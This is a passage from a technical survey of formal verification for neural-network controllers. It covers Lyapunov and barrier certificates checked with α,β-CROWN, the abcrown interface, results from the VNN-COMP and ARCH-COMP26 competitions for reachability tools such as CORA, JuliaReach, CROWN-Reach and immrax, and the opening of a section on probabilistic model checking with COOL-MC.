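The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the target. Actuator limits often restrict it. Suppose a plant moves from x to 2x + u with the policy u = -1.5x, but its actuator can only deliver actions between -1 and 1. Near the target, the next state is 0.5x as before. Above x = 2/3, the actuator is at its limit, and the next state is 2x - 1. A start at 0.9 leads to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, while a start at 1.1 leads to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8. The region of attraction consists of the states strictly between -1 and 1.

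To prove that a set S lies inside the region of attraction, it is enough to show that V shrinks by a fixed fraction in every step from S and that the loop never leaves S. The usual choice for S is a level set, the part of a box B in which V is below some level ρ. Write g(x) for the next state of the closed loop and κ for the fraction by which V has to shrink. The condition is then that every x in S satisfies

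V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

The next state g(x) is also in S, because it is in B and V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) < ρ. The same condition therefore applies to g(x) and to every later state. After t steps, V is at most (1 - κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it approaches zero. Since V is zero only at the target, the state approaches the target.

The requirement that g(x) stay in the box is easy to forget. It is needed because a learned V may also be low in the unchecked region outside the box, and a discrete-time loop could jump there.

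S usually has a curved edge, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Checking the condition on all of B would be too strict. In the limited-actuator example, with V(x) = x² and B = [-2, 2], a start at 1.5 leads to 2, so V rises from 2.25 to 4 and the check would fail, even though every start between -1 and 1 converges.

The solution is to move the edge of S into the formula. A statement about every x in S is the same as a statement that every x in B either satisfies the condition or lies outside S:

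(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ, for every x in B.

This condition holds in the example with κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.81. States at 0.9 or beyond satisfy V(x) ≥ ρ, and for states closer to the target, V shrinks enough. Even at 0.9, V would fall from 0.81 to 0.64, and it only needs to fall to 0.729. Repeating the check with different values of ρ would show that the condition holds up to about ρ = 0.90, which certifies starts up to about 0.95. The true limit is 1, so the certified region is slightly too small, but it never includes a state that fails to converge.

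α,β-CROWN first rewrites the formula as a list of "or" statements that must all hold. Staying in a box with n variables takes 2n inequalities, so a plant with six state variables gives 13 "or" statements, one for the decrease of V and twelve for the sides of the box. A piece passes one of these statements once the bounds prove either alternative for the whole piece. Pieces far from the target usually pass quickly because V is above ρ. Pieces that straddle the edge of S may need more cuts.

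According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work typically required V to decrease on the whole box and then used the largest level set that fits inside it. They give an example with two state variables, where the next state is x + 0.1u and the policy is u = -x. V is the sum of the squared state variables, and the box is the square where both variables lie between -1 and 1. Each step multiplies the state by 0.9, so every starting state in the square converges. The largest level set inside the square is a disc of radius 1, which covers only 79 percent of it. The "or" condition certifies the entire square, because ρ can be larger than V's maximum on the square.

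### Safety, disturbances and contraction

Other properties use the same trick of adding "or the state is outside the region" to a condition on a box.

A barrier function h is positive inside a safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a plant that moves continuously, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ -γh, wherever h ≥ 0,

with some constant γ > 0. h may fall, but ever more slowly as the state approaches the edge, and on the edge it may not fall at all, so the loop cannot cross. The form for the verifier is "rate of change of h + γh ≥ 0, or h < 0". The rate of change depends on the gradient of h. auto_LiRPA therefore extends the graph with the operations that compute this gradient and bounds them like any others.

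Despite the similar name, verifying a control barrier function shows only that safe actions are available, not that the trained policy chooses them. The condition requires that at every safe state at least one allowed action satisfy the inequality. When the action enters the plant's equations linearly, checking the corners of the set of allowed actions is enough.

Checking a Lyapunov function for continuous motion also requires its gradient. The tool checks that V falls fast enough wherever it lies between a small level c₁ and a larger level c₂, and that the motion points inward wherever the region V ≤ c₂ touches a side of the box. These conditions prove that every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. They don't prove convergence to the target, because the conditions leave out a small neighbourhood around it.

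Disturbances such as wind become extra inputs w with a box of their own. The condition on V is relaxed to

V(next) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) measures how much the disturbance can add and never exceeds some limit ν. If ν ≤ κρ and V(x) ≤ ρ, then V(next) ≤ (1 - κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The state therefore stays in the region under every allowed disturbance, though it may never settle at the target.

Contraction means that any two trajectories of the loop move closer together. In the small example loop, the distance between them halves with every step. The tool checks that the distance between a state x and a neighbour x + δ shrinks by at least a fixed factor. The distance measure may be learned and may vary with the state. Because δ has as many components as x, this check has twice as many inputs as a Lyapunov check on the same plant, which makes it harder.

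### The Python interface

Li and colleagues published their tutorial in May 2026 together with a Python package called abcrown. The user writes the whole formula as a PyTorch module, the standard building block for networks in that library. For the small example loop, a check that the next state stays below 0.6 could look like this:

```python
class SmallLoop(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
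        action = torch.relu(-x) - torch.relu(x)
        return x + 0.5 * action

x = input_vars(1)
y = output_vars(1)
solver = ABCrownSolver(SmallLoop(), x, y)

question = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x,
    output_vars=y,
    input_constraints=(x >= -1.0) & (x <= 1.0),
    output_constraints=(y[0] < 0.6),
)
print(solver.verify(constraints=question).status)
```

The module describes the loop. `input_vars` and `output_vars` create symbols for its input and output, and `IOConstraints` holds the box and the property. The output constraint describes the behaviour the user wants, whereas a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. `verify` returns one of the three usual verdicts.

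Two other calls use the same techniques. `compute_bounds` returns guaranteed lower and upper limits on the outputs and, on request, the straight lines used to compute them. By default, it spends up to 360 seconds splitting to tighten the limits. Users who want a fast answer can restrict it to a single pass. Calling it once per time step gives an over-approximation of the reachable set.

`minimize` searches for the input that makes an output as small as possible. It can be used in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly picks the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. Gradient search finds good candidates, and the bounds rule out pieces of the box that cannot contain a better one. For example, if the search for the lowest next state in the small example loop has found -0.5 at x = -1, the tool can discard [0, 1], because the next state there is at least 0. When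 the best candidate's value is close to the lowest remaining bound, the user has a guarantee that no much better solution exists, which ordinary gradient descent does not provide.

The interface has several restrictions:

- The module must return a single tensor, so users have to join several outputs into one. The inputs need a leading batch dimension, which the module must leave unchanged.
- The input region must be a box. Any other shape has to go into the formula as an "or" condition.
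- Output constraints accept only < and >, and the objective of `minimize` must be linear in the outputs. For a quadratic cost, the user adds the calculation to the module and minimizes the result.
- Every operation in the module needs a known pair of bounding lines. The list covers arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions, maximum and minimum, convolutions and the common activation functions.

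The tutorial's list of operators includes no if-then operation, so a plant that switches between modes, as VerticalCAS does between its nine networks, would need some rewriting to fit into a single module. The verifier is open source, but the competition version needs a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi on some benchmarks.

### Comparison with dReal and other solvers

Before network verifiers could handle whole control loops, researchers often used SMT solvers for such questions. These are general programs that decide whether any values satisfy a logical formula. One of them, dReal, handles formulas over the real numbers, including sines and exponentials. To check a Lyapunov condition, a user runs dReal to determine whether any state violates it. If the result is negative, the condition holds. Because dReal works with a tolerance, a positive result means only that some state violates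 the condition or comes close to doing so.

dReal also cuts boxes into pieces, but it narrows them down with interval arithmetic. In the small example loop, interval arithmetic gave a range twice as wide as the linear bounds with α = 0.5, and in a deep network the excess can grow from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues write that SMT solvers reach their limits when a formula nests the policy, the plant, the sensor and the Lyapunov function inside one another, and that work based on them has produced only simple controllers. Li and colleagues add that such solvers make little use of graphics processors.

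Other methods work only with certain kinds of formulas. Mixed-integer programming treats each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. It scales better than SMT solving, but the plant's equations must also consist of linear pieces, so a pendulum's sine has to be approximated. Sum-of-squares programming proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, so every formula must be a polynomial.

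Developers of α,β-CROWN made these comparisons. The tutorial's argument rests on how the methods work, and it gives no timings against dReal. The argument is plausible and consistent with the poor results of general-purpose solvers on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. Users can now test it on their own problems fairly easily, because abcrown includes a compatibility layer that accepts dReal scripts after a change to one import line.

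### Results on neural controllers

Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to certify controllers that do not receive the plant's full state. One of them balances a pendulum and receives its angle but not its speed. A second network, called an observer, estimates the full state. At each step, it predicts the next state from the plant's equations and corrects the prediction using the difference between the expected and actual sensor readings.

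Verification has to cover the estimation error as well as the state, which doubles the number of variables. The pendulum has four: angle, speed and the error in each. The team limited the motor's torque to a third of what gravity exerts on the pendulum when it is horizontal, so the motor cannot lift it directly from there. They also certified a controller and observer for a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. They describe these as the first neural controllers of this kind with formal stability guarantees. The proofs allow for a wrong initial estimate of the state, but they assume that the sensor has no noise and the plant follows its equations exactly.

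How the network was trained also affects how long verification takes. Li and colleagues report that, on the planar quadrotor, a model trained with the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

The yearly competition gives a broader comparison and includes cersyve, a benchmark proposed by researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University. It tests safety certificates for common control tasks with two to six state variables. Each file combines the certificate, the policy, the plant and the safety constraint in one network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The tool has to show that the certificate respects the constraint and that the closed loop never leaves the certified region. The benchmark covers the entire bounded state space, while most others in the competition cover small neighbourhoods around data points or part of the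 input space.

Of the 12 cersyve problems, six have a true property and six have a false one, probably because the benchmark includes two certificates for each task, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The table gives the results for eight tools, from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and from Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

| Tool | Proved, 2025 | Refuted, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 |
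|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 0 | 6 |

SuperSimple's row shows how much splitting contributes. The tool does not split. Its gradient search found all six counterexamples, but its bounds, computed by auto_LiRPA with tuned α, proved none of the six true properties. Other tools proved all six of those properties in 2026, within time limits that averaged about a minute and a half per problem.

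α,β-CROWN's lead has also become small. In 2025 it was the only tool to solve all 12 problems, and a year later three tools did. One of them, Vibecheck, is a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It also came second in the regular track of the 2026 competition, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0.

Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests Lyapunov stability for the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables. Each of its 80 problems is to prove or refute that the Lyapunov condition holds in a ring of states where V lies between two randomly chosen levels. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 68 and refuted 12, and no other tool appears in the results. A refutation means that the condition fails somewhere in the ring, not that the quadrotor would crash from there. These results are weak evidence of how α,β-CROWN compares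 with other tools, because its own team proposed the benchmark and few teams voted to include it. In 2026 the benchmark moved up to the regular track, with time limits that average less than half a minute per problem.

LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's equations, which contain sines and cosines, with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that more tools can read the problems. A proof on this benchmark therefore applies to the network. It would extend to the original equations only if someone also proved a bound on the approximation error, which could then enter the Lyapunov condition as a disturbance.

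## Four reachability tools on twelve shared benchmarks

Proving stability with α,β-CROWN requires a Lyapunov function. Reachability tools don't need one, but their proofs hold only up to a fixed time. Four of these tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) took part in ARCH-COMP26, the 2026 competition for closed-loop tools. A fifth, NNV, last took part in 2025. All five are open source.

### One control period at a time

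Most digital controllers work at a fixed rate. At the start of each control period, the policy reads the state and picks an action, which stays the same until the next reading while the plant keeps moving. The small example loop fits this pattern if the state changes at a speed equal to the action u and the control period is half a second. If the policy reads x, the state t seconds later is x + tu, so the next reading is x + 0.5u.

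For every control period, a typical reachability tool goes through the same steps:

1. It computes a set that contains every action the policy could choose from the current set of states.
2. It joins the states and actions into one set, treating the action as an extra state variable that does not change during the period.
3. It encloses the plant's motion over the whole period, including the moments between readings.
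4. It takes the set at the end of the period as the current set for the next one.

The tool then compares the computed sets with the specification. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, distinguish two kinds of question. To prove that the loop never reaches an unsafe state, the tool must show that the computed sets never overlap the unsafe set. To prove that every trajectory reaches a goal, it must show that the computed set lies entirely inside the goal at some time.

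If the sets fail this test, the tool returns "unknown", because the failure may come from states the loop can't reach. CORA and JuliaReach enclose a violating run with guaranteed bounds before returning "falsified", while CROWN-Reach relies on ordinary simulation.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, by Schilling and Zimmermann, proves that reachability is undecidable even for trivial plants and ReLU networks of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs. No tool can therefore decide every reachability question, however long it runs. Checking a ReLU network without a plant is only NP-complete, so a complete method exists for that problem, though it may be slow.

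### How the excess grows

If a tool stores only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, the computed range in the small example loop grows by half at every step, from ±1 to about ±58 after ten steps. The true range shrinks to about ±0.001 over the same ten steps.

The excess arises when the tool adds x and 0.5u. The policy computes u = -x, so the largest state never occurs with the largest action, but the tool allows for that pair. A better analysis of the network would not help, because the actions have the same range as the states and the plain limits already give that range exactly. Schilling and colleagues describe this problem as a loss of dependencies. It happens easily when a program alternates between a network tool and a plant tool that store sets in different ways, since each conversion can discard the link between state and action.

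Links between state variables matter as well. If a plant rotates a two-variable state by 45 degrees at every step, a square of starting states remains a square of the same size. A tool that stores only boxes aligned with the axes must enclose the tilted square in a new box at each step, with sides 1.41 times as long as the previous box's. After ten steps, the box's sides are 32 times their original length. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect.

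Li and colleagues suggest calling α,β-CROWN's bounding engine once per time step, but this avoids only part of the excess. The engine bounds policy and plant as one formula, so it keeps the link between x and u within each step. However, it bounds each state variable separately, so it loses the links between the variables from one step to the next.

### Sets that keep the links

A zonotope consists of a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between -1 and 1. Quantities that share a factor stay linked. In the small example loop, let x = a, with a between -1 and 1. On this range, the ReLU's graph stays within 0.25 of the line 0.5x + 0.25. With two new factors b and c for the errors, the tool can write

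ReLU(x) = 0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25b
ReLU(-x) = -0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25c
u = -a - 0.25b + 0.25c
next state = x + 0.5u = 0.5a - 0.125b + 0.125c.

The next state therefore lies in [-0.75, 0.75]. The action alone has a range of [-1.5, 1.5], which is wider than plain limits give. The result is still better because half of x cancels against the action. The limit now shrinks by a quarter at every step.

Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the factors, so they can describe curved sets. CORA uses them for both the network and the plant. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) replaces each neuron with a quadratic curve plus an error interval. For a ReLU on [-1, 1], the curve is 0.25(x + 1)², and the ReLU lies 0 to 0.25 below it. This error interval is half as wide as the one around the straight line. When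 the policy subtracts one ReLU from the other, the squares cancel and u is within 0.25 of -x. The next state is then within 0.125 of 0.5x, so its range is [-0.625, 0.625].

NNV uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but put linear conditions on the factors instead of only limiting each one to [-1, 1]. For a ReLU, a star set can require the output to be at least 0, at least the input, and at most the upper line from the previous section. These conditions give the exact range in the small example loop. NNV can also split a star at every undecided ReLU to get a network's exact output set, but n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ stars.

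The following table gives the computed upper bound on a state that starts in [-1, 1] when the tool keeps all dependencies between steps.

| Set representation | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 1.5 | 58 |
| Zonotope | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Polynomial zonotope | 0.625 | 0.009 |
| Star set | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| True set | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Star sets do so well here because both the policy and the plant are linear. Kochdumper and colleagues also compared the representations on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 neurons. The true output sets were curved, and polynomial zonotopes fitted them more closely than zonotopes or star sets, which cannot bend inward.

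A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval. The polynomial can include time as a variable, so a Taylor model can represent continuous motion. For the small example loop, x + tu with t between 0 and 0.5 covers the whole control period, and the error interval is zero. A pendulum's equation contains a sine, so the tool has to approximate the motion with a polynomial and include the difference in the error interval. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models to compute the plant's motion. Kochdumper and colleagues found that the error intervals of some Taylor-model tools grow rapidly, and they give this as one reason for CORA's shorter running times in their tests.

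Taylor polynomials also fit a function closely only around one point, and farther away the fit can get worse as the degree rises. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) on [-1, 1]. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the true range. An enclosure built on a Chebyshev polynomial, which is fitted to the whole interval, is only 1.3 times as wide. The problem is most severe for policies that switch between modes through steep sigmoid functions. In some of the paper's closed-loop tests, changing only the polynomial from Taylor to Chebyshev turned an "unknown" result into a proof. The change makes no difference when the equations are themselves polynomials.

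### What the user supplies and tunes

All five tools need the plant's equations, the trained network, the starting set and the property. All except immrax also need the control period, because immrax assumes that the policy reacts continuously. Many loops also need a conversion before or after the network. The cruise-control policy, for example, takes the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed as inputs, rather than the six state variables themselves. Closed-loop problems have no common file format like VNN-LIB yet, so users have to write each problem in the tool's own language.

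CORA is a toolbox for MATLAB, which is commercial software. It runs automatically on most competition benchmarks and can refine its approximations of individual neurons by itself. In 2026, its team still adjusted the settings for every benchmark to balance precision against running time.

JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network. Converting a Taylor model to a zonotope keeps the linear part exactly but replaces the nonlinear part with a box. If the model contains the term 0.6a², with a between -1 and 1, the tool stores it as 0.3 ± 0.3 and loses its dependence on a. Schilling and colleagues reduce this loss by keeping the old Taylor model for the state variables and replacing only the part for the actions. Even so, Kochdumper and colleagues identify this conversion as JuliaReach's bottleneck.

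For the small example loop, the input to JuliaReach could look like this, where `policy` holds the network:

```julia
@taylorize function SmallLoop!(dx, x, p, t)
    dx[1] = x[2]         # the state moves at the speed set by the action
    dx[2] = zero(x[2])   # the action stays constant between readings
end

X₀ = Hyperrectangle(low=[-1.0], high=[1.0])
ivp = @ivp(x' = SmallLoop!(x), dim: 2, x(0) ∈ X₀ × ZeroSet(1))
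loop = ControlledPlant(ivp, policy, Dict(:states => 1:1, :controls => 2), 0.5)

sets = solve(loop; T=5.0, algorithm_controller=DeepZ(),
             algorithm_plant=TMJets(abstol=1e-9, orderT=5, orderQ=1))
```

`T=5.0` covers ten control periods. `abstol` sets the error tolerance, and the two orders set the degrees of the polynomials in time and in the state variables. The user also writes a short function that compares the resulting sets with the safe or goal set. According to the documentation on JuliaHub, the controller doesn't have to be a neural network.

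If the sets are too wide, the user can split the starting set and analyze each piece separately. Choosing the splits often takes some experimenting. On the single pendulum, JuliaReach's developers cut the starting angles at 1.1 and 1.16 and the starting speeds at 0.09, 0.145 and 0.18, which gives 12 pieces of unequal size. NNV needed 1,400 pieces for the same problem in 2025.

CROWN-Reach bounds the network with auto_LiRPA, the engine behind α,β-CROWN, and uses Flow*, an older Taylor-model library, for the plant. The straight lines that bound the network's output can go directly into a Taylor model. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes doing this by giving the lower and upper lines the same slope. In the small example loop, the lines -x - 0.5 and -x + 0.5 enclose the action, so it becomes the polynomial -x with an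 error interval of ±0.5. These bounds are often tighter than those from pushing a Taylor model through the network layer by layer, because the backward pass takes the later layers into account. CROWN-Reach splits the starting set and analyzes the pieces in parallel.

immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, takes a different approach. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, build it on JAX, a Python framework for fast numerical computing. In its basic form, the tool turns the loop into a larger system whose variables are the lower and upper limits of the original ones. One simulated trajectory of this larger system then encloses all trajectories of the loop. Suppose the policy in the small example loop acted continuously. The upper limit then only has to move as fast as the states located exactly at that limit, where the action is known, so the limits shrink at the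 correct rate. A newer algorithm in immrax follows more flexible shapes than boxes around a central trajectory. JAX can also compute how the bounds change with the network's weights, which makes it possible to train a policy for tighter bounds.

NNV is another MATLAB toolbox, developed mainly at Vanderbilt University. Its documentation page *Neural Network Control Systems* lists classes for linear and nonlinear plants, in continuous or discrete time, and for plants that switch between modes. For nonlinear plants in continuous time, NNV calls CORA, so users also have to set CORA's parameters, such as the number of Taylor terms and the maximum error. Schilling and colleagues found that this combination loses dependencies at each change of representation. NNV ran out of memory on a model of a unicycle.

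NNV has since expanded mostly in other directions. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds support for video and graph networks, fairness properties and errors in a network's weights. It can handle the same plants as the previous version.

### Verdicts and times from the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP26 had 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. Each team chose its own settings and submitted its tool in a Docker container, which packages the tool with all the software it depends on. As Holzinger and Ladner (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, this let the organizers run every submission on the same server. It had a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory.

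Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools. The participants had to compromise on which benchmarks to use, and the selection may favor some tools. The times are only a rough guide to the tools' convenience because they leave out the hours people spent finding good settings. The server's specifications list no graphics processor, which CROWN-Reach and immrax could have used.

The table gives results for nine of the benchmarks, with times in seconds. A dash means the team reported no result. immrax has its own column for a different problem, in which the policy reacts continuously.

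| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax, continuous control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 | verified, 0.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | verified, 4.1 | falsified, 0.03 |
| Unicycle | 4 | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | verified, 7.1 | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | 4 | unknown | verified, 67 | verified, 825 | – |
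| Double pendulum, "more robust" policy | 4 | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | 12 | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | unknown | – |
| CartPole | 4 | verified for a smaller starting set, 227 | unknown | – | – |
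| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown | – |

The verdicts of CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradict one another. Wherever they differ, one tool found a proof and another returned "unknown". This is moderately good evidence that the verdicts are correct, since the three tools come from different groups and represent sets differently. Their agreement would not reveal an error in the benchmark itself, such as a wrong equation, because all three tools would share that error.

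The double pendulum has two policies, and only the one labelled "more robust" fails its specification. The two specifications differ, so the verdicts do not show which policy controls the pendulum better. In both cases, all four state variables start between 1 and 1.3. The "less robust" policy has to keep them between -1.7 and 2 for one second, while the "more robust" policy has to keep them between -1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. CROWN-Reach found that the "more robust" policy violates its limits when every variable starts at 1.3.

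The airplane's specification is also demanding. Its three orientation angles may start anywhere from 0 to 1 and must never exceed 1, so some starting states are already at the limit. The airplane may start with a sideways speed of up to 1, and it must stay within a distance of 1 for two seconds. When JuliaReach started every variable at its highest allowed value, the airplane drifted too far sideways within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds.

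### Sampled or continuous control

On the single pendulum, immrax returned "falsified" where the other three tools returned "verified". The pendulum is a ball on a rod, and a motor at the pivot pushes it toward upright. The ball starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, with an angular speed between 0 and 0.2. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, its angle from upright must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The policy updates the torque every 0.05 seconds.

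The policy only just meets this requirement. JuliaReach's page on this benchmark, *Inverted Pendulum*, also includes a run that starts at 1.2 radians with a speed of 0.2. The angle is still above 1 when the half second ends, so the specification fails. A small change in how the pendulum moves could therefore change the verdict.

immrax makes such a change, because it can only model policies that react continuously. The small example loop shows the effect. With sampled control, the policy picks u = -x once and keeps that action for half a second, and the state ends at 0.5x. With continuous control, the action weakens as the state approaches zero. The state then decays exponentially and ends at about 0.61x. If the specification required the state to be within 0.55 after half a second, the sampled loop would pass and the continuous one would fail.

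Something similar probably happens to the pendulum. When immrax's developers simulated it with continuous control from the upper corner of the starting set, it did not get below 1 radian in time. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different systems. The benchmark specifies sampled control, so the correct result for it is "verified".

Sampled control can also be unstable where continuous control is stable, which is the more dangerous case. If the policy in the small example loop picked an action only every 2.5 seconds, each step would turn x into x - 2.5x = -1.5x, and the state would swing further from zero each time. With continuous control, the state would shrink to 8 percent of its starting value over the same 2.5 seconds. A proof for continuous control would therefore not show that the sampled loop is safe. The same caution applies to immrax's "verified" result for cruise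 control.

immrax's result on attitude control is harder to interpret. The benchmark is about turning a rigid body such as a satellite, and the table of immrax's results marks it as falsified. The accompanying text, however, has the team verifying it. The same contradiction appears in the previous year's results, which Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) present in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. Their discussion sides with the table and attributes the difference to continuous control.

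A confusing line in the benchmark's description may have contributed to this disagreement. The description defines a set of states that the body should not reach within three seconds, then adds that the goal is to show that this specification does not hold. JuliaReach's *Attitude Control* treats the benchmark as an ordinary safety property, which is proved when the body avoids those states. The three tools other than immrax verified it in this sense. If immrax's developers followed the added line literally, their "falsified" could mean the same thing as the others' "verified", but the published results do not show whether they did.

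### Quadrotor, docking and CartPole

The quadrotor benchmark has 12 state variables and a five-second horizon. The drone has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. Its three position coordinates and three velocities each start between -0.4 and 0.4, and the other variables start at zero. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach found a proof only when the six ranges were a hundred times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

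CORA is still not the best choice for every problem. It returned "unknown" on the "less robust" double pendulum, while CROWN-Reach found a proof with 225 pieces and JuliaReach found one with 72. The double pendulum has only four state variables, but its equations are strongly nonlinear, so the number of state variables is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty.

No tool solved spacecraft docking. The plant is linear and has only four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The specification limits the spacecraft's speed depending on its distance from the target:

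speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance, at all times for 40 seconds.

Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between -0.28 and 0.28. At the smallest starting distance, 99, the speed limit is 0.403. The highest starting speed is 0.396, so the spacecraft can start less than 2 percent below the limit.

In *Spacecraft Docking*, JuliaReach puts a box around each computed set and compares the highest speed in the box with the speed limit at the box's smallest distance. These two values may belong to different states, so once the box has grown by a few percent, the check can fail even if every real trajectory obeys the limit. JuliaReach could prove the property when the starting velocities were halved, which raises the margin to about 0.2.

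Sasaki and colleagues say the benchmark remains unsolved because its specification is nonlinear. CORA's results suggest a second reason. Its computed set grew enormously over the 40 seconds, even though its simulations looked stable. Both teams' simulations suggest that the policy satisfies the specification, but they don't prove it.

CartPole is difficult because it has 500 control steps, compared with 50 for cruise control and the quadrotor, and each step adds some error. The policy acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, moving a cart back and forth to balance a pole. From the eighth to the tenth second, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the angular speed must all be within 0.001 of zero. CORA found a proof only after its team cut every range in the starting set to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the volume. CROWN-Reach lists its result on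 "Balancing", apparently the same benchmark, as unknown.

### Network sizes and progress since 2025

The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane's policy has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6). Tools can check some much larger networks in isolation, but closed-loop tools have to analyze the network again at every control step, starting from a set that gets less accurate each time. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that CartPole is hard to verify because of its high control frequency rather than the size of its network.

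The organizers used the same benchmarks and hardware in 2025 and 2026, so the results are directly comparable. The verdicts hardly changed, but JuliaReach became considerably faster on several problems. Its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the "less robust" double pendulum and from 16 seconds to 7 on the unicycle. Its developers had rewritten the libraries for Taylor models, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed down the old code. On attitude control, JuliaReach was slower than in 2025.

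Progress is easier to see over a longer period. On a laptop in 2021, JuliaReach took 93 seconds to analyze the unicycle benchmark and 34 minutes to analyze TORA, in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. In 2026, on a faster machine, it took 7 seconds and 66 seconds, so part of the gain may come from the hardware. Schilling and colleagues described their 2021 version as the first tool to analyze every problem in that year's competition, but the 2026 set contains a problem that no tool has solved.

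## COOL-MC: probabilities for policies in finite models

COOL-MC computes how likely a trained policy is to fail when the plant is a Markov decision process (MDP). The reachability tools in the previous section instead check whether any allowed trajectory breaks a rule, which is not useful when bad luck alone can cause a failure. For example, a patient with sepsis may die under the best available treatment, and a blood bank may run out of stock after an unusually busy day.

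### From an MDP to a Markov chain

An MDP has finitely many states and actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each next state, and these probabilities do not depend on what happened earlier.

Take an MDP with three states: critical, survived and died. The last two are final. A critical patient receives one of two treatments, which have these probabilities:

| Treatment | Survived | Died | Still critical |
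|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A policy that always gives the mild treatment removes the second row and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has only one list of probabilities for each state.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a language for stating properties of such chains. The requirement that the patient eventually survives with a probability of at least 0.7 looks like this:

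P≥0.7 (◇ survived)

The diamond means "at some point". Let p be the probability that a critical patient eventually survives. With the mild treatment, the patient survives in the next step with probability 0.3 and remains critical with probability 0.6. Therefore p = 0.3 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.75, and the property holds. With the strong treatment, p = 0.5 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.625, and the property fails. A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and the model checker Storm solves them together.

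A property can also set a time limit. P≥0.5 (◇≤2 survived) requires survival within two steps with a probability of at least 0.5. The strong treatment passes with 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The mild treatment fails with 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, although it is better in the long run.

The "until" operator, U, requires one condition to hold at every step until another becomes true. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* uses it for a simulated taxi:

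P≥1 (¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2)

The taxi must complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it has less than four units of fuel. In this paper, language models write the weights of the policy network directly, and COOL-MC checks the resulting policy. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of the listed states but met the requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights until the network chose an optimal action in 98.4 percent of the states, and the probability fell to 0. The percentages include states that the taxi never visits, and a single wrong action in a state it always passes through can make every trip fail.

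### How COOL-MC builds the chain

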